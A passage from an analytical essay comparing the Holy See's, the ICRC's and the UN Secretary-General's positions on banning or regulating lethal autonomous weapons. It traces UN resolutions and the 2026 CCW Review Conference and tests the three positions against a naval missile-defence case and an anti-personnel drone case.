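One item in the UN summary contradicts the Holy See much more directly. Among the possible military benefits, officials listed avoiding errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state or "moral, religious and ethical predisposition". Tomasi had treated a soldier's reluctance to kill as a safeguard, but on this view it may be a fault that automation can remove. The unnamed government is partly right, since hatred of the enemy's religion is also a predisposition, and removing it might save lives. But a machine would also lack mercy, and the summary does not explain why losing both would be an improvement.

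Some of the resistance to a treaty has little to do with law or ethics. Egypt blamed the lack of progress on states that believe they can keep an absolute advantage in these weapons. A government might accept the Holy See's whole moral argument and still refuse to give the weapons up while its rivals keep them. Such a government has reason to want a treaty that binds its rivals too, but if it expects to be ahead of them, it also has reason to delay one.

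### From the report to the Review Conference

On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for informal consultations in New York, an idea Guterres had raised in his report. States held them in May 2025. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it.

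These majorities are larger than the majority for a treaty. Canada, for example, voted for the 2023 resolution but told the Secretary-General that it was unclear what a treaty would contain.

The expert group in Geneva had until the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 to formulate "a set of elements" for an instrument, and its mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down and blames both countries. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, so his judgement is partisan, but his account of how the wording changed at the Review Conference is detailed.

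Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the week.

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The Holy See's working paper, which calls for a prohibition, is dated that Thursday, when other delegations were struggling to keep any commitment to negotiate.

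The supporters of a treaty made further concessions on Friday night. Around two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase Balestrero had welcomed in the expert group's plans in 2024. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

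ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The result seems to fall short of what the Holy See wants. The agreed text promises neither a treaty nor a ban, and none of the drafts that Løvold describes would have imposed a moratorium in the meantime. Activists cited in the article said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts.

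The number of governments that want a treaty had nevertheless grown. Fiji cited 109 in its reply in May 2024, and Human Rights Watch counted 130 in May 2026. The count of 98 at the Review Conference covers only one meeting of the CCW, which only 128 countries have ratified, so it does not necessarily mean that support had fallen. Since 130 is more than the CCW's membership, and some members oppose a treaty, a number of the supporters must be outside it. They can attend its meetings as observers but cannot take part in its decisions.

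Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now look outside the CCW. In 2024 Fiji had already proposed moving to the General Assembly, where small states are present and no single country has a veto. China, India and Israel had warned against parallel processes, and France preferred the CCW partly because it includes the states developing military AI. A treaty made outside the CCW could include the Holy See's proposed ban on targeting people, but Russia and the United States would probably not join, at least at first.

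The Holy See has previously joined a weapons ban without the states that have the weapons. In 2017 it was among the first to ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

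## How it compares with the ICRC and the Secretary-General

When the Holy See asked in November 2026 for a ban on systems that target people, the ICRC had been recommending one for five years. The ICRC's reply to Guterres, dated 19 March 2024, comes first in Annex II of the United Nations report. It summarises the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* in less than three pages, and much of the reply's wording could be used directly in a treaty.

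### The ICRC's rules

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by the role of people rather than by any technology. Once someone has activated such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the heat signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target and may not know when or where the strike will happen. In the longer submission, the ICRC counts mines, missile defence systems and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) as autonomous weapons. Several governments wanted to leave missile defences out. The ICRC can include them because, as the ICRC (2026) wrote in an advocacy paper, "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

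The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what will trigger them, or cannot limit their effects as international humanitarian law requires. The second is anti-personnel weapons, which are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or have target profiles that represent people. The quoted wording matches the ban on anti-personnel mines. Both prohibitions would cover developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using the weapons.

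The ICRC would let armies use other autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus carrying troops, which is a lawful target only while it carries them and may be back on its normal route before the weapon finds it. The ICRC would also limit where and for how long a weapon operates and how many times it can strike. Users would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off "to the maximum extent feasible". Under that wording, a commander who expects the enemy to jam communications could say that supervision was not feasible and instead use a weapon that destroys or disables itself when its task is over.

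The ICRC's first legal reason is that governments disagree about what IHL already requires. It also argues that a person's legal status can change too quickly for a target profile to follow. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), first published in October 2025, gives the example of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender. To a sensor, this may look much like a soldier about to shoulder one. States also differ on whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk. Swarms of weapons that miss such signs could leave no survivors, which may break the rule against denying quarter.

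The humanitarian reasons are the danger to civilians, the risk of escalation and the chance that police forces or armed groups will get hold of the weapons. The ethical reason is that killing by a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed.

The ICRC gives human control a narrower meaning than the Holy See does in its speeches. It says IHL requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not always direct control over the weapon itself. The ICRC draws this from existing rules, under which attackers must direct an attack at a specific objective, limit its effects and anticipate the military advantage. This partly answers Israel, which found no requirement of human control in international law. The ICRC does not insist that a treaty contain the words "human control", as long as the principle guides its rules.

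### The ICRC's position since 2024

The ICRC's largest change of position came before the Secretary-General's report. It had left open whether limits should take the form of law, policy or shared practice, but in May 2021 it called for binding rules (ICRC 2021), with the same two prohibitions it later sent to Guterres. Its 2025 position paper repeats them and would confine autonomous weapons that are not prohibited to situations without civilians. This is slightly stricter than its 2024 reply to Guterres, which referred to avoiding "concentrations of civilians", but the ICRC had already suggested the stricter limit in 2021.

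By August 2026 the ICRC had become more flexible about how negotiations could start. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the expert group's draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for them, although the draft contained only one of the two prohibitions the ICRC still wanted. The draft would ban the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, but it had no ban on targeting people. It also lacked the restriction to military objectives by nature, which had appeared in earlier versions. The ICRC supplied wording for both missing provisions and said that any eventual treaty would need them.

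The ICRC argues for acting soon because bans work best before armies adopt a weapon, as with blinding lasers, and because armies so far use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. That last claim may already be out of date. In a guest post for the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training, cites a report that a loitering munition attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without a human authorising the strike.

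### What Guterres would ban

Guterres gave his own conclusions in the last section of his report. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and said that international law should ban them. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems "that function without human control or oversight and that ..." and "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems".

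The "and" in the prohibition is ambiguous. If a weapon must meet both conditions, the ban adds very little, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal. Guterres more likely meant to ban two groups of weapons, which is how his officials described the bans many states wanted. In the next sentence he called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed", but he did not say the treaty should ban it separately.

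The same gap appears in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, which Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued on 5 October 2023. They described the moral line in nearly the same words and wanted international law to prohibit machines that can take lives "without human involvement". But when they proposed particular rules, they called for a ban only on weapons with unpredictable effects. For all others, they wanted human supervision and limits on targets, place, time and the scale of force. They asked leaders to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026.

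They also described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This is too sweeping, since engineers can train a system and then freeze its software before anyone uses it. The ICRC's position paper is more careful, and its main concern is systems that keep changing once in use.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, in a text the ICRC published. With the deadline four months away and no negotiations under way, they asked states to start negotiating immediately but did not give a new date for finishing. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that they did not ask for a blanket ban.

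### How the Holy See quotes him

In its October 2024 statement on conventional weapons, the Holy See supported Guterres's call for a treaty but quoted it only as far as "without human control or oversight". The quotation omits his further condition that the prohibited systems cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and his call to regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Holy See's general statement from the same month also mentions only a prohibition.

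The shorter version suits the Holy See's argument because it makes the absence of human control a sufficient reason for a ban, whether or not the weapon could comply with IHL. But the Holy See may have shortened it only to save space at the end of a speech about other weapons. Klare and Liang also ended their quotation before the part about regulation, and Balestrero had accepted restrictions alongside prohibitions that August. The Holy See's footnote cites the July 2023 policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, even though Guterres had repeated the call in his new report two months before the speech.

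The Holy See went further on the moratorium than Guterres, who did not ask for one in his conclusions, or the ICRC, which did not ask for one in its reply, though in 2021 the ICRC had mentioned national moratoria as one of several measures that could accompany a treaty.

### A ship and a drone

Two cases test how far the three positions agree. Neither Guterres, the ICRC nor the Holy See has ruled on the cases as described here, so the answers are the author's application of their texts.

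Suppose a warship far out at sea switches on a defence system that detects and fires at incoming missiles, while an operator watches and can stop it. The ICRC would allow this. Navies already use such systems, a missile is a military objective by nature, and the target profile does not represent a person. Near an airport or a shipping lane, the captain would have to consider what else might set the system off. Guterres would regulate the system rather than ban it, because it has human oversight and a navy can use it lawfully. The Holy See's 2026 proposal would also permit it, as long as nobody could foresee accidental casualties.

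The Holy See's earlier wording makes the answer less certain, because it called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons without defining them. If the moratorium used the ICRC's definition, navies would have to turn off their missile defences, which the Holy See's diplomats presumably did not intend. The phrase "controlled solely by humans", from October 2024, would also rule out these defences if taken literally.

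The operator may also have only seconds to react. The ICRC (2019) said that an operator needs awareness of the situation and enough time and a means to intervene for supervision to work. The Holy See's 2021 standard of supervision, reported by Zengarini, does not specify how much time is adequate.

Suppose an army sends a drone over a marked area to look for enemy soldiers. When it finds one, it alerts an operator and attacks unless the operator aborts. The ICRC would ban this drone because its target profile represents people and it can attack without the operator doing anything. Under the ICRC's rules, supervision is a condition for using weapons that are otherwise legal, so an abort button cannot make an anti-personnel weapon acceptable.

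Guterres's text could support either regulating the drone or banning it. An operator who can abort has some oversight, so the drone might be among the systems he would only regulate. But a machine that picks out a soldier to attack is surely engaged in the "autonomous targeting of humans". He would probably want the drone banned, though a government that hoped to keep it could quote his treaty proposal to defend it.

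In 2024 the Holy See had no clear answer, because it had adopted Guterres's ambiguous phrase about control and oversight. In 2026 its answer is the same as the ICRC's, because the drone targets people. How its moral argument applies depends on what the operator does. An operator who watches each soldier for a minute, looks for signs of surrender and lets the attack proceed has arguably made a decision in Pope Francis's sense. If twenty drones send alerts at once and the operator lets the time run out, it is hard to say that anyone has made a decision. The Holy See does not say in its speeches how much attention would be enough.

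### Legal rules and moral reasons

The ICRC offers rules that diplomats can draft and that build on soldiers' existing duties under IHL. The Holy See mainly offers a moral argument, which would still hold if machines obeyed IHL perfectly. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales applies this reasoning in *The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, accepting that autonomous weapons might be more precise and kill fewer civilians but saying that this does not override the need for human supervision.

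The commander's decision is a difficulty for the Holy See's argument, but the ICRC uses it to justify strict limits. The ICRC writes in its position paper that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack is "always made by a human". Deveraux starts from the same point, but the ICRC concludes that commanders must satisfy themselves in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They can do that only if the area is small, the time short and the type of target stable.

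The ICRC also answers the claim that machines will follow the law better than soldiers. In its 2021 paper, it says the proper comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who use weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. It concludes that autonomy makes IHL even harder to obey. The comparison is fair, but the ICRC supports its conclusion by reasoning about how the weapons work, without field data.

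The ICRC's legal case against anti-personnel weapons depends partly on what machines can do. If engineers built a drone that recognised surrender and injury as reliably as a soldier does, that case would be weaker. The ICRC would then have to rely more on ethics, where it is much closer to the Holy See than its treaty language suggests. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC asked whether machines may take over life-and-death decisions "irrespective of compliance with international law". It said that the lasting objections apply to simple and sophisticated technology alike, and that it matters how a person is killed as well as whether they are killed. In 2021 it added that removing people from the decision also removes the possibility that someone will choose not to use force when the law would allow it. Tomasi had made almost the same point about mercy in 2014.

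The ICRC argues mainly from law and the Holy See mainly from morality, but both hold that machines lack moral agency however advanced they become. The Holy See's case would lose most of its force without the moral argument, while the ICRC can make much of its case without it. The ICRC's position paper leaves ethics outside its scope and derives the main limits from international humanitarian law, so governments that distrust moral arguments still have a legal argument to answer.

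A Catholic moral argument can also lead to the ICRC's rules. Owuamanam objects that when an autonomous weapon kills, no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". He calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed to target people, and for strict regulation of the rest.

But the moral argument covers cases that the rules do not. Suppose the drone searches for tanks instead of soldiers. A tank is a military objective by nature, so the ICRC would allow the attack within its limits, although the crew would probably die. In 2021 the ICRC acknowledged that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, though it called them "most acute" for weapons that target people directly. The Holy See's 2026 wording does not settle the case, because the drone targets a vehicle but the crew's deaths would hardly be accidental. Yet if a machine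 cannot properly decide to kill a soldier on foot, it is hard to see why it could properly decide to kill the soldiers inside a tank.
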